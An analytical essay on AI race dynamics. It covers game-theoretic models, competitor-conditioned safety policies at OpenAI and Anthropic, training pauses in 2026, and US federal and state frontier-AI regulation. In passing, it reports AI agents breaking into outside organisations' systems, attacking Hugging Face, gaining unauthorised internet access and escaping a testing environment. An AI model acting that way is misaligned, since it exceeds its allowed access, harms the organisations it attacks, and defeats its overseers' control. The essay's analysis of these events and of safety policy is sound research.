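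Models that include the disaster differ on how much it matters. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), both players race however large the disaster would be. Roussel and colleagues find that a large enough disaster makes both countries pause. The difference may depend on whether holding back makes the disaster less likely. If a country's rival will release a dangerous system anyway, holding back won't prevent the disaster, so its size doesn't affect the country's decision.

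Roussel and his co-authors assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When two countries are nearly level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, both race. With greater fear of catastrophe, each will pause if it trusts the other to do so, and with greater fear still, each pauses whatever the other does. In another case the leader pauses while the follower races, much as in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. They think there is currently limited room for a moratorium, though growing fear of uncontrolled AI could create more. Their concession that room is limited is notable because two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which wants a moratorium.

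Even companies that care only about profit may sometimes stop development. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each stop permanently. If the danger eventually outweighs the profit from continuing and each company can immediately see what the other does, both stop, because each knows that its rival would have no reason to continue alone. But if the companies are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, they may race until disaster strikes. Trust matters too, because a company gains little by stopping if its rival never will. When trust is moderate, faster monitoring can even do harm, because each company prefers to wait for the other to stop first.

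*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a fixed rate. At low risk, racing is the only stable outcome. At moderate risk, the companies may race or keep pace with safety research, and at high risk racing is no longer stable.

For example, suppose full-speed development by both companies raises their profits by 10% a year, and safety research advances half as fast as AI does at full speed. If developing AI beyond what safety research can handle carries a constant risk of disaster, both companies earn more by slowing down together once that risk exceeds 5% a year. Each is still tempted to get ahead, and the temptation is harder to resist when developers can hide their internal models for a long time. This supports Amodei's call for embedded evaluators. The companies in the model ignore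 harm to everyone else, so they may race even when the public would reject the risk. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

### Limits on speed and spending on safety

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares three racing developers with the same developers under a common limit on research. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common limit, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4%.

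The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the strength of competition so that developers choose to race at that speed. The model is therefore not evidence that developers will race that fast, but it is useful for comparing rules. If every developer had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%, because each would still gain by going faster. One developer slowing down alone achieves much less than a speed limit on all of them. The White House Accord of September 2026, in which six companies agreed to safety controls and audits, sets no speed limit and so doesn't slow the race in the model.

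In this model, if every developer published its findings immediately, none could get ahead by hurrying, so all of them would slow to the coordinated pace. Andreessen and Horowitz, by contrast, support open source partly because they want faster progress. In practice, developers publish late and keep some findings secret, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed. Beyond a certain market size, companies in this model race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Mergers can help in some cases. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competing companies may also wait too long, hoping to learn from a rival's experiments.

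### The assumptions that drive the results

The most dangerous races have a single large prize. Han and colleagues vary the length of the race while keeping the prize at 10,000 points and the earnings from each round at 4. In a race of 100 rounds, the prize averages 100 points a round, and carelessness spreads even when the risk of a setback is 60%. When the race lasts a million rounds, the prize averages only 0.01 points a round, so the earnings from each round matter far more and careful developers do better at the same risk. The adoption race looks more like the long race, so a model with one winner describes it poorly.

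Most of these models also assume that safety slows development, as do people who put speed first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a reason to think it often does, since a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious rivals. But careful work can make a product more reliable or keep spies out. If safety did not slow teams down in the basic model, every team would choose total safety, however much it hated its rivals.

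The basic model's last major assumption is that a disaster harms everyone equally. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, points out that every company receives nothing after a disaster, whichever company caused it. This makes the follower more willing to take risks, because holding back doesn't protect it from the leader's mistakes.

Suppose instead that a disaster ruins only the team that causes it, and that the other team values this outcome at 0.6. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the follower gets 0.6 by staying back whether the leader succeeds or fails. The leader can raise its safety from 0.5 to 0.8 before the follower would gain by overtaking. A race is therefore more dangerous when a disaster would harm everyone, as losing control of superintelligence would, than when a faulty product would mainly hurt the company that made it.

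## Whether competition has weakened developers' safety commitments

In the basic model of an AI race, a leader with a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. Two American developers have since made their written safety commitments depend partly on what competitors do. OpenAI has reserved the right to relax a safeguard if another developer goes ahead without one, and Anthropic now promises to delay a dangerous model only in certain competitive situations. Neither company names China in those passages.

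Yet both companies interrupted their own training in 2026, amid fierce competition. What a company promises in a policy can differ from what it does when something goes wrong.

### Promises that depend on rivals

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that lets it relax a safeguard if rivals go ahead without one. The framework covers severe risks such as help with biological and chemical weapons. When it announced the change, OpenAI said that before adjusting its requirements it would confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

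OpenAI's condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds. If a rival releases a model that will help anyone make a poison, OpenAI could argue that loosening its own filters adds little risk, because people can already get that help. Every other developer could make the same argument in turn, and the industry could end up with filters only slightly better than the worst company's. OpenAI also decides itself whether it has met the conditions. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of a move from mandatory to voluntary testing for disinformation.

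Anthropic's change was larger. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its AI advanced faster than its safety procedures, in the wording that PC Gamer quotes. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research group, the pause covered deployment as well as development. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with narrower ones. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a "highly capable" model is one that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and the company's commitments depend on who else has such a model:

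- If Anthropic has one, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are as good.
- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

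The list omits the case in which a competitor is close behind and careless, so Anthropic does not promise to delay then. That case is probably the usual one, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but any company is free to do that, so the clarification gives outsiders no further commitment to hold it to.

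Anthropic may sometimes justify going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' models pose the risk anyway. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve.

The table sets these two changes beside three others that loosened a commitment.

| Date | What changed | Reason given | Rivals mentioned | Effect on practice |
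|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic extended the interval between rounds of safety tests from three months to six | Avoiding rushed tests | None | It could test less often |
| February 2025 | Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons | Global competition for AI leadership | Other countries, none by name | It could seek weapons work |
| April 2025 | OpenAI added its competitor clause | Shifts among frontier developers | Other developers, none by name | None until OpenAI uses the clause |
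| May 2025 | Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that a security standard must stop | Called a "minor revision" | None | Fewer threats to guard against |
| February 2026 | Anthropic made its promise to delay depend on competitors | Collective action, unclear thresholds, political climate | Other developers, none by name | No pause was in force, so none ended |

Google came closest to citing China. When it dropped a limit on what its AI may be used for, two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Most readers would have assumed they meant China. But the change did not affect how carefully Google tests its models.

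Anthropic's policy mentions foreign governments mainly as actors that might steal AI models. It recommends that the industry protect the most dangerous models against attackers backed by "top-tier states". Rivalry with China is a reason to strengthen that safeguard.

### Weaker promises and actual practice

Anthropic explained version 3.0 as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others moved ahead, it wrote, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. No rival had forced Anthropic to abandon a pause; the company wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

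A promise to pause is useful only when pausing would set the developer back, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it faced that situation. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some no longer believe any developer's commitments.

In exchange, Anthropic took on a duty to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a safety roadmap, whose contents it describes as public goals rather than "hard commitments". It published its first report in February and *Risk Report* (2026) in August. On 6 October the company completed one of the roadmap's goals, almost three months early. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes the result, an automated system for finding ways round the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic compared the system with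 the efforts of outsiders it pays for such discoveries. Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result, but the system is still a practical improvement, made after the company had weakened its promise.

Anthropic keeps changing the policy and can rewrite it within weeks. It had revised version 3.0 four times by 8 July, when version 3.4 took effect. Some revisions added checks; one in April let the Trust request outside reviews of the Risk Reports. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic activated part of the policy in November, before it sold shares to the public, so the company evidently still uses it.

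The evidence about testing is thinner. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. A race to the bottom would produce shorter reviews, but OpenAI was also automating its tests, and a faster test can be just as good. It would help to know whether the shorter reviews missed problems that longer ones would have caught.

Late safety documents are easier to interpret. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. Google may have run every test on time, but outsiders couldn't check the results during those weeks, when the public was already using the model. A company in less of a hurry could have released the model and the card together.

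### The slowdowns of 2026

Against these cases stand several delays, all by American developers.

| When | What the developer delayed | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic held back its Mythos model | Safety, according to Amodei |
| Summer | Anthropic paused higher-risk training for several weeks | Its models had broken into outside organisations' systems |
| August | OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face |
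| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its limits in tests |
| September | Meta disclosed that it had delayed its Muse model | Safety and security, according to Mark Zuckerberg |
| November | Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks | No incident; it had raised its own safety standard |
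| November | Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models | Safety measures needed to keep up with development |

OpenAI's September training pause is the best documented. During it, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the pause as 11 days. In a separate review of OpenAI's internal systems, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

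A developer will therefore stop for days or weeks after an accident, even with rivals close behind. This is limited evidence against a race to the bottom, because a short pause may be in the developer's commercial interest. A company whose agents have attacked another business faces lawsuits, angry customers and possibly new laws. A developer also loses less by stopping when its nearest rival has just had an accident too, as Anthropic and OpenAI both had that summer.

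Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence, because no incident forced it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety by then. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused general releases. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that it moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, including senior technical leaders. Those people would otherwise have been making models more capable or cheaper to run.

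Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know the delay had happened, since nobody else saw the original date or will see the new one. But the post also gives the best reason to believe Anthropic. The company told prospective investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement in a share prospectus can lead to legal trouble.

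The post is more persuasive about the cost of the delay. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, so the products that earned money that quarter arrived on schedule. Investors did not treat the delay as a disaster either, as the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

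A six-week pause is also small compared with the recent speed-up in AI development. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if the company stopped all development for six weeks and kept up that pace for the rest of the year, it would make as much progress in the year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the earlier pace.

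The Mythos delay may have set Anthropic back further. Amodei wrote in October that holding the model back had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches quotes him. He was answering Nathan Calvin, a critic whose list of Anthropic's retreats included version 3.0 and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reviews that list and Amodei's own, which includes strict filters on biological information, a refusal to sell to companies based in China and a clash with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a good deal through these choices, but suspects that other considerations forced several of them.

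The two lists are compatible, because a company can give up months of lead on one model while spending heavily to build the next one faster. Neither list shows what Anthropic would have done without competitors.

### What scorecards can measure

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index compares companies more systematically. Outside experts grade each company on subjects such as risk assessment, safety policies, governance and openness, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received grades in the C range, while Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and the three Chinese companies received grades in the D range.

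All five American companies were competing with each other and with China, so the existence of a race can't explain why three of them did better than the other two. Their leaders' beliefs may matter, or a company with a strong product may find it easier to take precautions. A single set of grades also can't show whether standards are falling. To show that, the panel would need to grade the same companies on the same criteria every year, and give more weight to what they do than to what they publish.

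Counting published policies has a similar weakness. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI promised to say what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. METR counted 12 companies with published safety policies in 2025. Such a count would include Anthropic both before and after it changed its policy in February 2026. But the new policy makes delay depend on what competitors do, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's Seoul commitments. A useful tracker would have to record the conditions attached to each promise.

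### American rivals and Chinese ones

Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The admission is awkward for a company that recruits people on its reputation for safety, but it is also convenient, since blaming rivals sounds better than saying that the old promise had become too expensive.

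If competition has weakened developers' safety commitments, most of the pressure probably comes from other American companies. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The gaps between American developers are much shorter. If a developer were two months ahead of its nearest American rival and nine months ahead of its nearest Chinese one, a six-week delay would use up three-quarters of its lead over the American rival but only a sixth of its lead over the Chinese one.

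Amodei also names a commercial cause, warning in his September essay of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives". But he cites authoritarian states to explain why he rejects a complete halt. He seems willing to slow down only so far because of China, and competition from other American companies limits what he will promise alone.

Competition with China may also weaken safety commitments indirectly, by discouraging regulation. In its post explaining version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) complains that policy has shifted towards "AI competitiveness and economic growth" and that federal action on safety has been slow. If politicians hold back rules for fear of China, American developers stay free to undercut each other on safety, and each has less reason to make demanding commitments. A company could then weaken its policy because of the race with China without mentioning the country.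 This explanation fits Anthropic's statements, but it depends on whether fear of China held the rules back, and Congress had other reasons to do little.

Competition can also raise standards, and Amodei hopes for such a "race to the top." Within a few months of Anthropic's first safety policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them.

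Copying seems to work best for practices that are visible and fairly easy to adopt. A rival can publish a policy or let in an evaluator without falling behind. But Mowshowitz says the evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. A long pause is harder to copy because a company can gain ground by pausing later than its rivals.

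A careful company may also be tempted to treat its own lead as a safety measure. Calvin's list quotes Anthropic as saying that "you can’t do safety from second place". On that view, almost any reason for caution would become a reason to hurry. Amodei is less absolute. He writes that his Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front, which leaves room to accept second place for the sake of caution.

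### Explanations that need no rival

Anthropic gives two other reasons for rewriting its policy, and both have some support.

The thresholds in Anthropic's old policy were hard to use. The company had to decide whether a model had crossed a set level of ability and, if so, apply stricter safeguards. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the result was also ambiguous, and stronger models were available before the trial finished. Two weeks before version 3.0, when it did not yet need to defend the new policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its public log that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of the thresholds for AI research.

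Unclear thresholds still explain only part of the change. They are a good reason to replace a fixed list of tests with a broader argument about safety, as Anthropic did, but they don't justify making a delay depend on whether a competitor is close. When Anthropic was unsure in the past, it applied the stricter safeguards, and it says the burden was reasonable.

Anthropic's other reason is that one company may be unable to build the highest safeguards alone. It cites a report by the think tank RAND, which says that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Rivals don't make that problem harder, but under the old promise, a company that could not build the safeguard would have had to stop, perhaps for years. Competition makes stopping so damaging that the technical problem and the competitive one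 are difficult to separate.

Some of the smaller changes seem to have little to do with either. After completing one round of tests three days late, Anthropic extended the interval between rounds from three months to six so that its staff would not have to rush. Almost any organisation might relax an internal deadline for that reason. Revenue can also be a motive without a race, since even a monopolist would rather sell a finished model than withhold it.

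### Separating the causes

In 2025, Google dropped its weapons pledge about two weeks after DeepSeek released R1, and OpenAI added its clause in April. The timing suggests a possible link to Chinese competition, but R1 came out on the day Donald Trump took office, so the dates alone can't show which influenced the companies, a strong Chinese model or a new US government hostile to regulation, or whether either did.

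Developers' internal records would be much better evidence. For each model, a developer knows how much testing it planned, how much it did and when it learned of a rival's launch. If companies cut planned tests when a rival's launch was near and restored them when the rival delayed it, competition would be the likely cause. Comparing how companies responded to American and Chinese launches would show which country's developers put more pressure on testing. Embedded evaluators could collect this information if developers let them see release decisions as well as models.

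Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides a partial measure of whether competition weakens the company's commitments, because it lists both what Anthropic plans to do whatever others do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that even their own chief executives could not misuse it to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan for such AI is to keep detailed logs, try ambitious security projects and publish the results, without guaranteeing how safe the AI will be.

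Amodei's November proposals show the gap more clearly. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build a more capable one. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, and that he presents his company's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The wait he proposes is four to six times as long as Anthropic's. Part of the difference may come from caution about an untested idea, and proposing a law is easier than obeying one. But some of it probably comes from the disadvantage of adopting a longer wait before competitors do.

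A third column would help to separate the effect of Chinese competition from that of American rivals. Each developer could say how long it would wait alone, how long if every American developer had to wait, and how long if Chinese developers had to as well. If most of the increase came from including the other American developers, an American law would solve most of the problem. If it came from adding the Chinese developers, the pressure from China would be real and only an agreement with Beijing would relieve it. Companies could exaggerate, so their answers would be more credible if they were prepared to sign them as binding conditional promises.

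A more immediate test comes in January 2027. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if its safety work falls short. If a competitor releases a stronger model in the meantime and Anthropic starts training before it meets its own standard, that would be strong evidence that competition had displaced a safeguard. Outsiders could recognise this only if they knew the standard before training began.

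## Whether lawmakers have given up rules for speed

Since January 2025, Donald Trump's administration has argued in a series of documents that American AI companies need fewer rules. Over the same period, California, New York and Illinois adopted laws on the safety of frontier models, and Congress has not overridden them so far. Among state AI laws, Colorado's was cut back the most, and it regulated the use of AI rather than the training of frontier models.

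### The administration's reasons

Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, removing the main federal safety rule for frontier models. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which told officials to review the policies made under Biden's order and undo any that stood in the way of American leadership. The order set a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" but did not mention China.

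The Republican Party had promised in its July 2024 platform, six months before DeepSeek released R1, to repeal Biden's order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". So Washington's clearest retreat from a safety rule was probably due at least as much to party politics as to a close Chinese rival.

In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump made the competitive argument more openly, writing that "global competitors" were racing to exploit AI and that the United States needed "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The administration wanted to keep federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws, but it was willing to set requirements for AI on subjects it cared about. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) lists export controls and national security screening among the strict controls in the plan. According to Akin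 Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), Trump issued three orders alongside the plan, and one tells federal agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality first.

Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, is the clearest official statement that the race calls for weaker rules. He wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win. He also gave reasons unrelated to China, such as the trouble that 50 sets of state rules cause start-ups. The order gives a Justice Department task force the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws and denies states with "onerous" ones some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President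 or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, replied that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. That seems right, but an order can still make a law expensive for a state to keep, because the state may have to defend it in court and give up money.

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress to override state laws and set a "minimally burdensome national standard". AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the framework as a proposal (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026). On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement. Under the statement, a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". This argument is about which law takes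 priority and does not depend on whether China has an AI industry. EPIC told the FTC that it had no power to preempt state law. By the end of November none of these attempts had produced a federal statute.

Concern about security led the Trump administration to bring back a form of review. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary government review of some frontier models before release, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports. Biden, by contrast, had required developers to report. Reducing burdensome regulation is still among the order's goals, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step.

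### The White House Accord

On 29 September, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

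- Each company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities and for unintended hacking.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

These are sensible steps, but each company chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. A company could therefore keep its promise by passing an easy audit. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would watch over it.

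Earlier that day Trump had promised never to stifle AI. "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot," he said, according to the Associated Press's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). But the accord didn't replace any existing rule, and its signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. The accord might make a law easier to pass, because the companies would already be paying for the audits.

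### What the states kept

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a clause in a large budget bill to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Its opponents included state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The senators were less united than the count suggests, because Ted Cruz, who had championed the clause, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. Still, the Senate left this power with the states, even though both parties there talk about beating China.

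In September 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and could give the public a "false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and respect protections for whistleblowers, but does not ban the release of dangerous models.

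New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with a ban much like the one in SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to agree to drop the ban and lower the fines before she signed the bill that December, shortly after Trump's order against state AI laws. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says a common framework is emerging from the three states' laws.

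The states therefore kept rules on disclosure and gave up the bans on release. Fear of China may have contributed, but so may lobbying and the fear that companies would leave. Newsom's stated objection was to how the bill decided what to regulate.

Colorado's retreat went further. Legislators passed a broad AI act in 2024, which Governor Jared Polis signed with misgivings, and postponed its start in 2025. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notifying people, which EPIC says removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original act, but no court had ruled. The lawsuits may have hurried legislators, but they can't explain the postponement, because it came before Trump created the task force to challenge state laws.

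Utah provides better evidence that federal pressure can stop a rule. HB 286, a bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia, would have made large frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The order of events suggests that the letter mattered. The quoted passage doesn't mention China, so the case is better evidence of the administration's influence over a Republican legislature than of the race's effect.

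Fiefia's bill doesn't seem to have hurt him with voters. In June he won a primary against a sitting Republican senator with 69.5% of the vote. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia plans to bring the bill back. In 2026, Connecticut's governor signed SB 5, a broad AI law, after the trade group CCIA asked him to veto it.

### The FRONTIER Act

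The main attempt to write a federal safety law began on 4 June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would also have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

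Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, said that America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through 50 different state laws, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. In July, after an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment, she used the race to argue for safety rules, saying in a press release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan that innovation and guardrails were "both necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries". The two positions are compatible, because a single national rule can be strict.

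In a letter of 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze, warning that technology companies would use it to get state laws struck down in court. Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that most of it went to the House Science Committee, while the rules for frontier models became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which the two introduced on 23 July.

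The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold Anthropic proposed in June. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the largest companies have the most duties, and that each group must also meet the requirements for groups of smaller companies.

| Developer | Size over the previous three years | Main added duties |
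|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks by the time of release; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI development costs of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI development costs of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to assess its safety work continuously, with access to unredacted records |

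A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. California's SB 813 had proposed a similar role for private verifiers.

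These duties don't require a developer to get official approval before each release, so they should delay models far less than China's licensing did in 2023. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days. The secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. A developer that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day.

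A developer could also demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. That is more protection than Anthropic had when the Commerce Department cut off its foreign users in June 2026. But the bill might not have prevented that order, which was based on general national security grounds rather than an imminent catastrophe.

The verifiers would have to make a difficult judgement. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk. Unlike OpenAI's competitor clause, the bill's definition doesn't mention competitors, but a developer could still argue that staying ahead of China is a benefit. A generous reading of the definition would allow this, making the race argument part of the safety test.

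### From a ceiling to a floor

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing or incident reporting. According to Trahan's summary, the clause was aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States would still have been able to protect minors, enforce general laws and regulate how companies use AI.

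On 19 November Trahan proposed what she calls "floor preemption", in which federal law would set a minimum, replacing weaker state laws and letting stronger ones stand. If federal law required one safety audit a year and Illinois required two, Illinois could not add the second audit under the July version. Under the new version, a developer covered by both laws would have to do two audits.

The change removes much of what the industry hoped to gain. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, told a panel on 1 December that the main question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach". A floor doesn't guarantee one, since a company might still face stricter laws in several states. Butler argued on the same panel that Congress could solve this by matching the strongest state protections, which would leave states with less reason to go further.

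Lau and colleagues cite a *Politico* report that the new version would also require more incident reporting, and disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Trahan had not released the full text, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. He had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

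### What the November elections changed

In the November 2026 midterms, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. From January they will decide which bills reach a vote, so Congress is now unlikely to pass a law that overrides strong state AI rules. Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments, which may pass new AI laws sooner than Congress does.

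A strict federal law is still difficult to pass. Most bills in the Senate need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. To override a veto by Trump, they would need two-thirds of each chamber, including 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives if everyone votes.

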